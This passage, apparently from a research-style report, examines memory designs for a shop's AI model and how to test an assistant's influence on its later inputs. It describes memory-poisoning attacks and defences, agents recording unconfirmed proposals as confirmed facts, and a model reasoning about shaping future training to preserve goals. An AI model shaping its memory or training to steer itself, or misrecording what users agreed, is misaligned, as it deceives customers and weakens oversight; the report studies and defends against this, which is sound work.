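If $n$ independent probes reveal nothing, the shop can be 95% confident that the probability of a probe revealing something is below $\varepsilon$ when $(1-\varepsilon)^n \leq 0.05$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this takes 299 probes. Questions that differ only slightly in wording aren't really independent, so the shop should vary the subject and the method too. The result applies only to the kinds of probe the shop tried.

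A locker code is easy to test because a model is unlikely to guess it, but a pregnancy is harder to test because the assistant might infer it from an order for maternity clothes that the customer never asked the shop to erase. To tell whether the deleted message still has an effect, the shop needs a second invented customer who placed the same orders but never mentioned a pregnancy. If the assistant suggests baby clothes to both equally often, the suggestions probably come from the orders. If it suggests them more often to the customer whose message the shop deleted, some trace of the message has probably survived.

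## Measuring what an assistant loses without self-edited memory

Each restriction described so far also limits what the assistant can learn from its work. Suppose the shop's assistant discovers that a delivery company's tracking page rejects parcel numbers that contain spaces. With a self-edited memory, it could save this and use it in the next chat. Under the shop's rules, it has to wait for the summarizer or an employee to save it, or discover it again. The shop needs to know how many tasks go wrong as a result, and what each alternative costs.

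### Changing only the memory rule

A fair comparison keeps the model, tasks, tools and context budget the same and changes only the rule for writing memory. There are six conditions to run:

| Condition | What the assistant gets from earlier sessions | When a new lesson becomes usable |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | Never |
| Fixed read-only notes | Notes that people wrote before the test | Never during the test |
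| Human-curated notes | Entries that people wrote or approved | Once a person has dealt with it |
| Append-only raw record | Search over verbatim transcripts | The next session, if the search finds it |
| Summarizer-written store | Notes by a separate model | After the nightly run |
| Self-edited store | The assistant's own notes | The next session |

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, provide a useful measure. They run each system with and without its accumulated experience, then divide the improvement by the room there was to improve:

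$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. Suppose the shop's assistant solves 60% of its tasks without memory, 80% with a self-edited store and 75% with a nightly summary. The gains are 50% and 37.5%. Switching from self-editing to the nightly summary loses five percentage points, a quarter of the 20-point improvement from self-editing.

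The context budget is easy to get wrong because ten extracted facts may take up ten lines, while ten chat messages take up several pages. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* that some extracted memories looked competitive when systems were compared at an equal number of entries, but this advantage often weakened at an equal number of tokens.

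### From MemGPT to customer testimonials

The case for self-editing goes back to two systems from 2023. MemGPT treated the context like a computer's limited working memory and moved text between the context and outside storage. In Reflexion, an agent that failed a task wrote down what had gone wrong and read the note before trying again. ReasoningBank (2025) extended the idea by storing solution patterns for use on new tasks. Ding and colleagues point out that agents that learn from reflection usually judge their own attempts, so one misread failure can become a lasting rule.

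Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that agents did 39% better on an internal test of complex searches with both the memory tool and context editing, which clears old tool results from the context, than with neither. With context editing alone, they did 29% better, so adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over context editing alone. The test is weak evidence about learning from one session to the next, because it measured performance on long searches.

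The most impressive numbers come from customer testimonials. Anthropic quotes the online retailer Rakuten as reporting 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency, and quotes Wisedocs as reporting that it checks documents 30% faster. Harvey's sixfold rise in completion rates, which Anthropic reported for dreaming, is the same kind of evidence. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of these improvements came from memory.

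Anthropic also reports that file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. The ratio doesn't show how large either gain was, but it suggests that a ban on self-written notes could reduce performance more as models get better at writing them.

### Controlled tests of self-written notes

The closest to a fair test across sessions is a paper from Apple, *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026). *SCLATE* ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays of assistant tasks, using the agent programs Claude Code and Hermes, with each program's own notes switched on or off. The table shows the share of tasks passed and also lists one model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, separately.

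| | Claude Code, average | Claude Code, Gemini | Hermes, average | Hermes, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own notes off | 48.0% | 63.9% | 50.2% | 73.4% |
| Own notes on | 60.6% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 77.8% |
| Own notes plus nightly consolidation | 66.8% | 79.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Self-written notes helped every model in both programs, by 4 to 22 percentage points. However, agents with their notes off could still search old transcripts, so the "no memory" condition included a raw record, though most models rarely searched it. Searches of past sessions made up 7.6% of Gemini's tool calls and at most 1.6% of any other model's. Without notes, Gemini lost only 4.4 points in Hermes but 15.3 in Claude Code, so a model that searches often can still do much worse without notes.

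Nightly consolidation raised the scores of all ten models. But it ran on top of the agents' own notes, so the result doesn't show what a summarizer could achieve if it alone wrote the memory.

Asawa and colleagues compared self-written notes with plain history more directly. Their benchmark covers six kinds of work, such as answering 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names. Some agents kept the whole history in context, and others kept a notepad they updated themselves. The researchers also tested Mem0 and ACE, the system from *Agentic Context Engineering*.

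| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Own notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Own notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Own notepad | 9.4% | $13.30 |

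The notepad did worse than plain history with Claude and GPT, and its small lead with Gemini was within the margin of error. Claude with the notepad was the best of all at carrying lessons over when conditions changed, but it adapted less well to new information. The comparison favors plain history because each task had only tens of problems, so the agents could keep most of the record in view. An assistant with a year of chats has to search its record instead.

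### Recalling facts

Several 2026 studies compared searching verbatim conversations with searching facts that a model had extracted from them. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compared the two forms while keeping the rest of the system the same. On LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, verbatim text scored 67.4% and extracted entries scored 45.4%. On another benchmark, verbatim text scored 43.9% and extracted entries 28.0%.

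Zhou and colleagues tested six extraction systems. The best scored 64.0% on LongMemEval-S, while the best verbatim search scored 78.0%. On a second benchmark, the gap was about two points. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that verbatim search outscored up to twelve memory systems in six of seven settings, though its lead in one of those six was 0.13 points.

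The result depends heavily on the search. With an older search model, Zhou's verbatim method scored 63.2%, slightly below the best extraction system. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) explains that extracted facts are easier to find, but extraction permanently discards details. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the loss by skipping the search and giving the model the entries that came from the right messages. Four of the six extraction systems still did substantially worse than verbatim text.

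Systems using extracted entries were better at identifying questions that the history couldn't answer. On such questions, Zhou's best extraction systems scored 76.7% and 76.2% on the two benchmarks, compared with 70.0% and 61.2% for verbatim search. Extracted entries also helped when the answering model was very small or had little room in its context. An found that adding extracted entries to verbatim text did not detectably reduce accuracy, so the shop could search both.

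The shop probably loses little recall by banning self-edited notes if it has a good search over transcripts. But in most of these systems, separate model calls extracted what was stored, so the studies mainly compare a raw record with a store written by a summarizer. Among Zhou's verbatim methods, searching only the user's messages did best on average, so leaving out the assistant's messages, as the shop might do for its summarizer, need not hurt recall.

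### Keeping up with changes

The evidence on changing facts is less consistent. On LongMemEval-S questions about updated facts, Zhou's best verbatim search scored 88.9% and the best extraction system 79.2%. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra (2026) tested agents that had to act on a fact and found something closer to the opposite. When a fact had changed, success rates ranged from 30% to 95% with similarity search, depending on the model, and from 70% to 100% with stores that update the old value when a new one arrives.

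Mishra's agents acted on a correctly retrieved value only 55% of the time. A model may compare dates when asked for someone's current address, but an agent halfway through a delivery may use the first address it sees.

An updated store doesn't have to be self-edited. In Mishra's test, summaries written by a language model were among the stores that kept performing well, and the shop could keep an address in an ordinary database field.

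Updating memory does not guarantee better performance either. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts were fully reversed. An append-only memory and one that kept only the latest value both scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Bao and colleagues examined Mem0's write decisions and found that fewer than 2% changed or deleted stored text. When they made Mem0 append-only, its accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%.

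Every kind of memory does badly on questions where one change implies another, such as which branch is nearest to a customer after she moves. In Bao's tests, verbatim search scored about 4% on these questions, and no other memory system reached 10%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 48% with the whole history in context and 82% with only the relevant passages, so finding those passages is evidently the harder part of answering. Being able to edit its notes would help the assistant here only if it noticed the connection when the customer moved.

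### Reusing procedures and finishing long projects

Self-written notes are most likely to help with procedures, because the agent that solved a problem knows which step mattered, but the notes may still be useless. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports results from Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which puzzles return with new inputs and an agent with good notes should need fewer attempts. Hermes loaded its notes on nearly all of 175 returns but saved almost no effort, because the notes contained general advice. When the researchers told agents to keep one working program per puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of the effort that learning could have saved.

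Retrieval can also miss a good note. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent program that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected six entries before seeing the task. The agent received the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle came back and its rule was available. A test of self-edited memory can therefore give poor results because of an instruction or a search setting.

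Extraction is especially harmful to procedures. When Bao and colleagues replaced verbatim text with extracted facts, the score for learning from examples fell from 47.7% to 15.4%, probably because extraction broke up the worked examples. Curated skills beat self-written ones in *SkillsBench*, and raw records beat stored rules on household and shopping tasks. An assistant barred from using self-edited procedures could lose the 4 to 22 points that Jung and colleagues measured if it gets nothing in their place. It should lose much less if it gets checked procedures or automatic search over past cases.

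The loss is hardest to judge for projects that last weeks, because the history no longer fits in the context and the plan may change hourly in ways that no employee follows. In an experiment Lorica describes, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model had saved plans and tested rules.

Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, claims that an agent that queries its own event log matches or beats specialised memory on all major benchmarks, and that dreaming adds nothing with strong models. The claim needs an independent test because Kumar's company, Hatchery, proposes such a design. It also fits poorly with Jung's finding that nightly consolidation helped all ten models.

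A single memory may not suit a long and varied project. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), choosing a type of memory for each of 398 mixed problems produced better results than using one shared history and cut the estimated cost of model calls by 65% to 72%.

For long projects, the shop could allow a working file that the assistant edits freely and that software deletes when the project ends. This would preserve the plan without letting it influence unrelated work. The file would still carry the assistant's words from one day to the next, so the shop would have to treat the whole project as one episode.

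### Tokens, waiting and staff time

The shop should record these quantities separately, since a rule can reduce one while increasing another. In Zhou's tests, the most efficient extraction system used 114,000 tokens and took six minutes to extract facts from one LongMemEval-S history, while the least efficient used 2.7 million tokens and took three and a half hours. Verbatim search needed no language model until someone asked a question. The most efficient extraction system then used about 700 tokens per question, compared with 1,800 for verbatim search, so it would take about 104 questions to save as many tokens as the extraction had used. Its accuracy was also 14 percentage points lower.

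Keeping a raw record can shorten setup but make customers wait longer when they ask a question. In one of Bao's speed tests, verbatim search was ready in 50 seconds, while the other systems took between 18 minutes and more than two hours. But each verbatim search took about 2.3 seconds, compared with 1.1 for Mem0. Reloading the entire history every time is simple but rarely sensible. In Mishra's tests, the best alternative provided 2.7 to 3.9 times as much benefit per dollar.

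The staff time needed for human approval depends on the number of entries. Reviewing hundreds of customer notes a day takes hours, but an assistant that works on similar tasks may propose only two new procedures a day. At two minutes each, an employee could check them in four minutes. Human approval may therefore be practical for procedures even where it takes too long for customer notes.

### A fix learned on the third task of the day

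Delay affects every design in which the assistant must wait for another writer to update its memory. Suppose the assistant does 40 similar tasks a day and discovers the trick with the parcel numbers on the third. It could use the trick in the other 37 tasks that day if it had a self-edited store, but with a nightly update it does them all without it. If 30% of tasks fail without the trick, the delay causes about 11 failures.

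More generally, if the assistant does $n$ tasks a day, learns a fix on task $k$ and can use it after $d$ nights, it does $nd - k$ tasks without the fix. A second night for review raises that number from 37 to 77, and a total wait of five nights raises it to 197.

How much this matters depends mostly on how long the fix stays useful:

| The fix stays useful for | Later tasks it could help | Share missed with a nightly update |
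|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 37 | 100% |
| 5 days | 197 | 19% |
| 60 days | 2,397 | 1.5% |

A nightly update is therefore nearly useless during a one-day website fault, but almost as good as self-editing for a lasting quirk of the tracking page. In urgent cases, an employee can add the fix sooner. If they add it after the tenth task, only seven tasks miss it. Software could also search the day's transcripts before each task, or the assistant could handle related tasks in one session, where the fix stays in context. If all 40 tasks start at the same moment, self-editing has little advantage because the tasks are under way before the fix exists.

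The delay also holds back wrong fixes. If a wrong fix does four times as much harm per task as a right one does good, using fixes immediately helps overall only when more than 80% of them are right. A trick for entering parcel numbers is easy to test on the spot, but a claim like "Customers have 60 days" isn't, so the shop should accept the delay for that claim.

### The experiment that would measure the loss

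None of these studies ran all six conditions or measured staff time. The shop, or a research group with more patience, could do so as follows:

1. Prepare 30 simulated workdays of 40 tasks, covering recall, changing facts, procedures and one long project. Change some facts and procedures halfway through.
2. Give every condition the same model, the same tools and 2,000 tokens of memory per task. Give all the writers, human or model, the same instructions about what is worth keeping.
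3. In the raw-record condition, have software search before every task, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the model likes to search. Block access to old transcripts in the other conditions.
4. Have employees handle the entries in the human-curated condition, and time them.
5. Record success, tokens and the number of tasks between a lesson's discovery and its first use, separately for each type of task.
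6. Repeat each condition with the tasks in different orders.

The number of repetitions matters more than the number of tasks, because an early lesson affects everything after it. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, five runs per condition give a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference between two conditions, so a real loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Twenty runs per condition reduce the standard error to just under 1 point.

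Twenty runs of each of the six conditions would total 144,000 tasks. The computing might be cheap, since Mishra's 23,440 short episodes cost $42.57 in total, but longer tasks on stronger models would cost far more. The human-curated condition would take 40 hours of staff time at four minutes a day.

The researchers could especially help an undecided shop by also copying the self-edited memory on day 15, locking the copy, and running the remaining days with both versions. If the assistant does about as well with the locked copy, most of the benefit came from the early notes. The shop could then let its assistant write notes during a trial period, have an employee check them, and make the memory read-only afterwards.

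## Testing how much influence over later inputs remains

If the shop locks its assistant's notes after a trial period, the assistant can't edit them, but its words can still end up in its later inputs through transcripts, summaries and customers. The shop can measure how often this happens by changing one of the assistant's answers and checking whether those inputs change too.

### Changing one answer in a copy of the system

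The tester makes two copies of the whole system, including the memory stores, transcripts, search index and retrieval counts. In one copy, the assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a coat. In the other, the tester changes "30" to "60" and leaves everything else alone. The test has five steps:

1. Save the state of the system just before the answer, and restore it in both copies.
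2. Insert one version of the answer in each copy.
3. Run the nightly summary, any review and the next 20 sessions in both copies, with the same models, settings and incoming messages.
4. Save the full context that the software loads before each reply.
5. Compare the two copies session by session.

If $c_t$ and $c'_t$ are the two contexts in session $t$, and $d(c_t, c'_t)$ counts the claims that appear in only one of them, the change first reaches the assistant in session

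$$T = \min\{t : d(c_t, c'_t) > 0\}$$

After repeating the test with many different chats, the shop can report how often a difference survives (the share of tests in which $T$ is 20 or less), how large it is (the average $d$) and when it appears (the typical $T$). The tester compares contexts as well as replies because the model may ignore an entry in one session and follow it in the next.

*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) uses paired runs to measure the harm from attacks on memory. For a valid comparison, the copies must not share a memory, tool database, search index or cache. To measure the influence of one store, the tester also has to remove the original text from the prompt, the logs and every other store. Otherwise the assistant could read the 60-day promise in a reopened transcript, and the tester would wrongly attribute the effect to the summary. Mao and colleagues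 met this condition by keeping the first transcript out of the follow-up session.

The tester must also decide where the customers' messages come from. Replaying recorded messages leaves out any influence the assistant has through what customers say next. Having a model play the customers includes that influence but adds random variation.

### The control run

Even identical copies soon diverge, because language models choose words partly at random. The summarizer may write "wants to return a coat" in one copy and "asked about returning her coat" in the other. The tester therefore needs a third copy, which also gets the 30-day answer. The difference between the two 30-day copies shows how much variation to expect from chance alone.

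With 200 chats, the results might look like this. The figures are invented.

| At any point in 20 sessions | 60-day copy against 30-day copy | Two 30-day copies |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts differ in at least one word | 99% | 98% |
| Contexts state different return periods | 31% | 4% |

Almost every pair differs in wording, so comparing words is useless here. The changed answer caused a gap of 27 percentage points in the comparison of claims, with a standard error of roughly 3.5 points.

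Using the same random seed in each copy reduces the noise but can't eliminate it, because once the texts differ, the same random numbers can select different words. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting drift in agents' memory, restores both copies from one checkpoint with the same seed, repeats each pair three times and takes the majority result.

A second control, in which the user doesn't make a particular remark, helps the tester find out what that remark did. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark about a subject such as anxiety or numbers while chatting about something else, such as organising a garage. The assistant wrote its own notes and later answered an important question. Across five models, 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned the subject of the remark, compared with at most 5% without the remark.

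The effect on later answers was much less clear. Gemini left out important information 14 percentage points more often than in a baseline without the earlier chat. But the same chat without the remark raised omissions by 11 points, and the other three could have been chance. The remark itself had a clear effect only on DeepSeek, at 8 points. A change that nearly always reaches the notes may therefore alter few answers, so the shop should report the two results separately.

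### An error followed for twelve turns

The closest published version of this test is in *When Errors Become Memories*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They built 144 15-turn conversations, replaced the assistant's third answer with either a correct or a wrong one, and tracked the effects over the next 12 turns. A larger model played the user.

The experiment used four copies of each conversation to separate the wrong answer's influence through the memory software from its influence through the simulated user. In the first copy, only the memory software received the wrong answer, while the user saw the correct one. In the second, only the user saw the wrong answer. Both received it in the third copy, and neither did in the fourth. The shop could separate the two routes by showing the summarizer "60 days" and the customer "30 days", and then the reverse.

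With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the wrong answer made the assistant's next reply 58 percentage points more likely to contain the error. Twelve turns later, the effect had fallen to 4 points. With OLMo3-7B, it fell from 64 points to 7. The error lasted longer in memory, and a direct question could still bring it out after it had disappeared from ordinary replies. A tester who reads only ordinary replies would therefore conclude too early that the error was gone.

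Most of the lasting effect came through memory, and less through the user's next question. When both routes carried the error, the combined effect was usually no larger than the sum of their separate effects, and sometimes smaller, probably because one route alone was often enough.

How long the error lasted also depended on the type of memory. It gradually faded when software rewrote a single summary after every turn, but stayed in the store for nearly the whole test when the software saved each turn as a separate entry. An append-only memory would presumably behave like the second kind.

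Xiao and colleagues kept only the 120 to 125 conversations per model in which the wrong answer had entered memory. Their results therefore show how long an error lasts once software has stored it, but not how often such an error enters memory. The models were also small, and the turns belonged to one continuing conversation.

### The odds of a statement getting through

The shop can estimate the rest by multiplying the chances at each stage. Suppose a statement by the assistant passes the summarizer 30% of the time, a reviewer approves 90% of what passes, and 20% of later sessions retrieve the approved entry. The chance that the statement reaches any one later session is

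$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.054$$

or 5.4%. This sounds small, but the entry remains in the store and can turn up in many sessions. If each session retrieves it independently, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ sessions is

$$P(n) = 0.3 \times 0.9 \times (1 - 0.8^n)$$

which is 26.7% for 20 sessions. Treating the sessions as 20 separate chances of 5.4% would give 67%, which is wrong, because the statement enters the store once or not at all. However many sessions follow, the chance can't exceed 27%, the probability that the entry was admitted.

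This makes the summarizer and reviewer more important than the search software over a long period:

| Change to the system | Reaches any one later session | Reaches at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 26.7% |
| Sessions retrieve the entry half as often | 2.7% | 23.7% |
| The reviewer approves half as many | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| The entry expires after five sessions | 5.4%, then zero | 18.2% |

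Less frequent retrieval mostly delays the influence. Stricter approval narrows it, provided the reviewer rejects the right entries, which people often fail to do.

The odds change if the assistant repeats itself. If it makes the same statement in ten sessions, and each attempt has an independent 27% chance of admission, the store admits it at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.73^{10} = 0.957$$

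or 95.7%. Even with half as many approvals, the figure is 76.5%. But the attempts may not be independent. A reviewer who recognises the 60-day claim as false on Monday will probably reject it on Tuesday too. In the extreme case, where every attempt has the same outcome, repetition adds nothing and the chance stays at 27%. The shop can narrow this range by inserting the same statement in several chats during a paired test. Repetition also leaves ten transcripts with the same false claim in them, so it is easier to notice.

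Real rates vary widely between systems. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested planted malicious content on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. The content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases and had its intended effect in 59.6% of those. The whole chain, from planting to effect, succeeded in 50.3% of cases. These rates are much higher than the shop's invented ones, partly because the agents could write to memory without a reviewer and the later tasks contained cues meant to bring the content back.

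A statement can also be stored in memory as more certain than it was. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) checked the stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, for proposals that the user had never acknowledged. Of those the agents had stored, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. A reviewer who sees "Customer has agreed to a store credit" has little reason to suspect that the assistant suggested the credit and the customer never replied.

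### What outside attackers have managed

Attacks provide the best evidence that someone without write permission can influence a memory. Lin and colleagues describe one attack that planted lasting malicious records through ordinary queries alone, and another in which the attacker controlled only a web page that the agent visited during normal work.

In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) tested how much filtering new entries helps. In a simulated shopping service, attackers could upload pictures as ordinary users but couldn't edit the assistant's memory. Without a defence, the pictures steered later recommendations through memory in 82.3% of cases. Cleaning every picture before the software stored it reduced this to 45.2%, so more than half of the effect remained. Tracking where each picture came from barely helped, because the attackers' pictures really had come from ordinary users.

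Adding a second check at retrieval cut the success rate to 8.3%. The software removes retrieved memories one at a time, has the agent plan again without each, and flags any memory whose removal changes the plan a lot. This small paired test runs on every request and added about 6.5 seconds to each, or 1.8 seconds when the runs were done in parallel.

An assistant without write permission is in a similar position to these attackers, because its text reaches memory only if another program or person adds it. Unlike the attackers, it takes part in every chat. But attackers design their material to get past the defences, and an assistant that isn't trying to influence its memory does not. These attacks show that influence can continue without write permission, but the shop can't use their success rates as estimates for its own system.

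### Whether restrictions can only narrow and delay

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes a feedback loop in which an agent's decisions determine what enters memory, and memory shapes its later decisions. A sceptic could argue that taking away the agent's write permission never breaks this loop:

1. The assistant's answers change what happens next, such as what customers say and which complaints reach the staff.
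2. A store has to reflect what happens if it is to remain useful.
3. Whoever updates the store can't fully separate what the assistant caused from what would have happened anyway.
4. Every useful update therefore carries some of the assistant's influence, and a restriction can only make that influence smaller or later.

The first premise is hard to dispute if people listen to the assistant. The third is also plausible, since Kaneko and colleagues found that an assistant's assumptions entered summaries through users' own words. A good log lets staff identify many such cases, but it doesn't record what a customer would have said if the assistant had answered differently.

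The second premise is the weak one, because many stores don't need to reflect what happens in conversations. If the shop writes its return policy before it launches the assistant and never changes it, the 30-day and 60-day copies will contain the same policy after any number of sessions. A store that gets updated can be equally safe if its updates come from a source the assistant can't affect, such as an official list of public holidays. Either restriction completely removes the assistant's influence on the store.

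Removing an assistant's influence from its whole context takes more than restricting its memory, because customers can still repeat its words and reopened chats can restore them. Few assistants that talk to people are as isolated as a model that compares weather readings with a fixed manual and starts fresh each day. That model comes closer to having no influence over its later inputs, because nothing it writes changes the weather.

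If 200 paired tests find no difference, the shop can be 95% confident that a change survives in fewer than 1.5% of similar cases, but it can't conclude that a change never survives. To establish that, the shop has to show that changes have no route into later inputs, for example because the filesystem rejects every write and nobody updates the store.

The sceptic's objection therefore holds for memories that learn from conversations, which are the kind most people want, but not for restrictions in general. Ding and colleagues note that an agent that resets after every task automatically meets several safety conditions, such as the requirement that deleting a memory also removes every copy derived from it. A persistent agent has to meet each condition separately.

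### When a slow and visible route is safe enough

A shop that wants its memory to learn might accept some influence as long as people can notice a bad entry and remove it in time. How much time they have depends on how often there are sessions that could retrieve the entry. With the figures above, an admitted entry waits five sessions on average before its first retrieval. For a note about a customer who visits once a month, that is about five months. But if the shop has 500 sessions a day that might each retrieve a shared entry, the average wait is about 14 minutes. A weekly review would be soon enough for the customer's note but far too late for the shared entry.

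People also have to undo the effects, and repairing the most visible part may not be enough. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested an agent with an editable description of its own character. The edited version told the agent to be concise and decisive. As the agent followed it and accumulated memories, its score for this trait rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the change remained. Clearing the memories as well would have made the agent's inputs the same as the control's. The experiment used one small model and five tasks, so the percentage could be very different for other models or tasks.

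Xiao and colleagues also tested repairs. Three turns after the error, they restored the conversation, the memory or both to a version without it. Restoring the conversation alone removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring memory alone removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. They had a clean copy to restore from. The shop will have one only if it saves snapshots in advance, and restoring a snapshot also discards any good entries added since. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed.

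Removing individual entries keeps the good ones but is less reliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen and colleagues asked agents in general terms to clean up their poisoned memories. The agents removed the harmful content and kept all the required harmless entries in 56.1% of cases. A person with access to the logs might do better, but would also have to deal with entries derived from the bad one. Lin and colleagues report that, in agents that learned new skills from earlier work, deleting the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting everything derived from those skills recovered more, but not all of it.

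A slow and visible route is probably safe enough for ordinary customer notes if the shop saves snapshots and checks the notes before customers return. It isn't safe enough for refunds or other actions the shop can't reverse.

### Ability and incentive

In a paired test, the tester chooses the altered answer, so the result shows how the assistant's words can affect its later inputs, but not whether the assistant would choose its words to affect them.

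Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if a behavior would improve the system's performance, revealed if the system would learn the behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. Training may not reveal an incentive that is present, and a system may not pursue a revealed incentive because the behavior is too hard to learn.

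In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with its past self earns 0 points per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5, so agents have an incentive to cooperate. But agents trained with an ordinary method that counted only the current reward almost always defected, so their behavior didn't reveal the incentive.

This changed when the researchers trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but large groups often came to cooperate, partly because selection favored agents whose earlier choices had improved their later scores. Rotating the agents mostly prevented this cooperation, although agents in groups of ten with very frequent selection still cooperated in as many as 20% of rounds.

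In their simulated news recommender, the same kind of selection made the audience change more for a given level of accuracy, but only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. A weak system may therefore look safe because it can't yet find the strategy. A shop that ran ten versions of its assistant for a month and kept the best-scoring one would select in a similar way, even if its developers trained each version on single chats. If some versions' notes or habits of speech made later sessions easier, the shop would tend to keep those versions.

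Højmark and Newman (2026) reviewed transcripts from the large language model GLM-5.3 at the safety organisation Apollo Research. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, they reported that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions might shape future models through training. In some cases it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The test environments didn't mention training or future models.

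In the examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could help a model preserve goals its developers would reject. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of the model's habit of thinking about how its work would be scored during reinforcement learning.

Neither result concerns memory. Krueger's agents chose between two actions or made simple predictions and had no store of text to influence. GLM-5.3 reasoned about training, not about notes that a later session would read. A model that can consider its influence on training could presumably also consider its influence on those notes, but neither study tested whether a model words its answers so that a summarizer will save them.

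The shop could test this by giving the assistant the same customer messages under two system prompts. One would say that a summarizer will read the chat and update the notes for later sessions. The other would say that software will delete the chat when it ends. If the assistant makes more statements such as "I've noted that you qualify" under the first prompt, it is responding to the expectation that the chat will be recorded.

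That response might be harmless, since a helpful assistant would also try to leave a clear record. To check, the tester could include cases where a misleading note would make the assistant's later sessions easier but serve the customer worse, such as one that discourages her from asking for refunds. Finding no difference in the assistant's behavior would be reassuring only if it believed the prompts.
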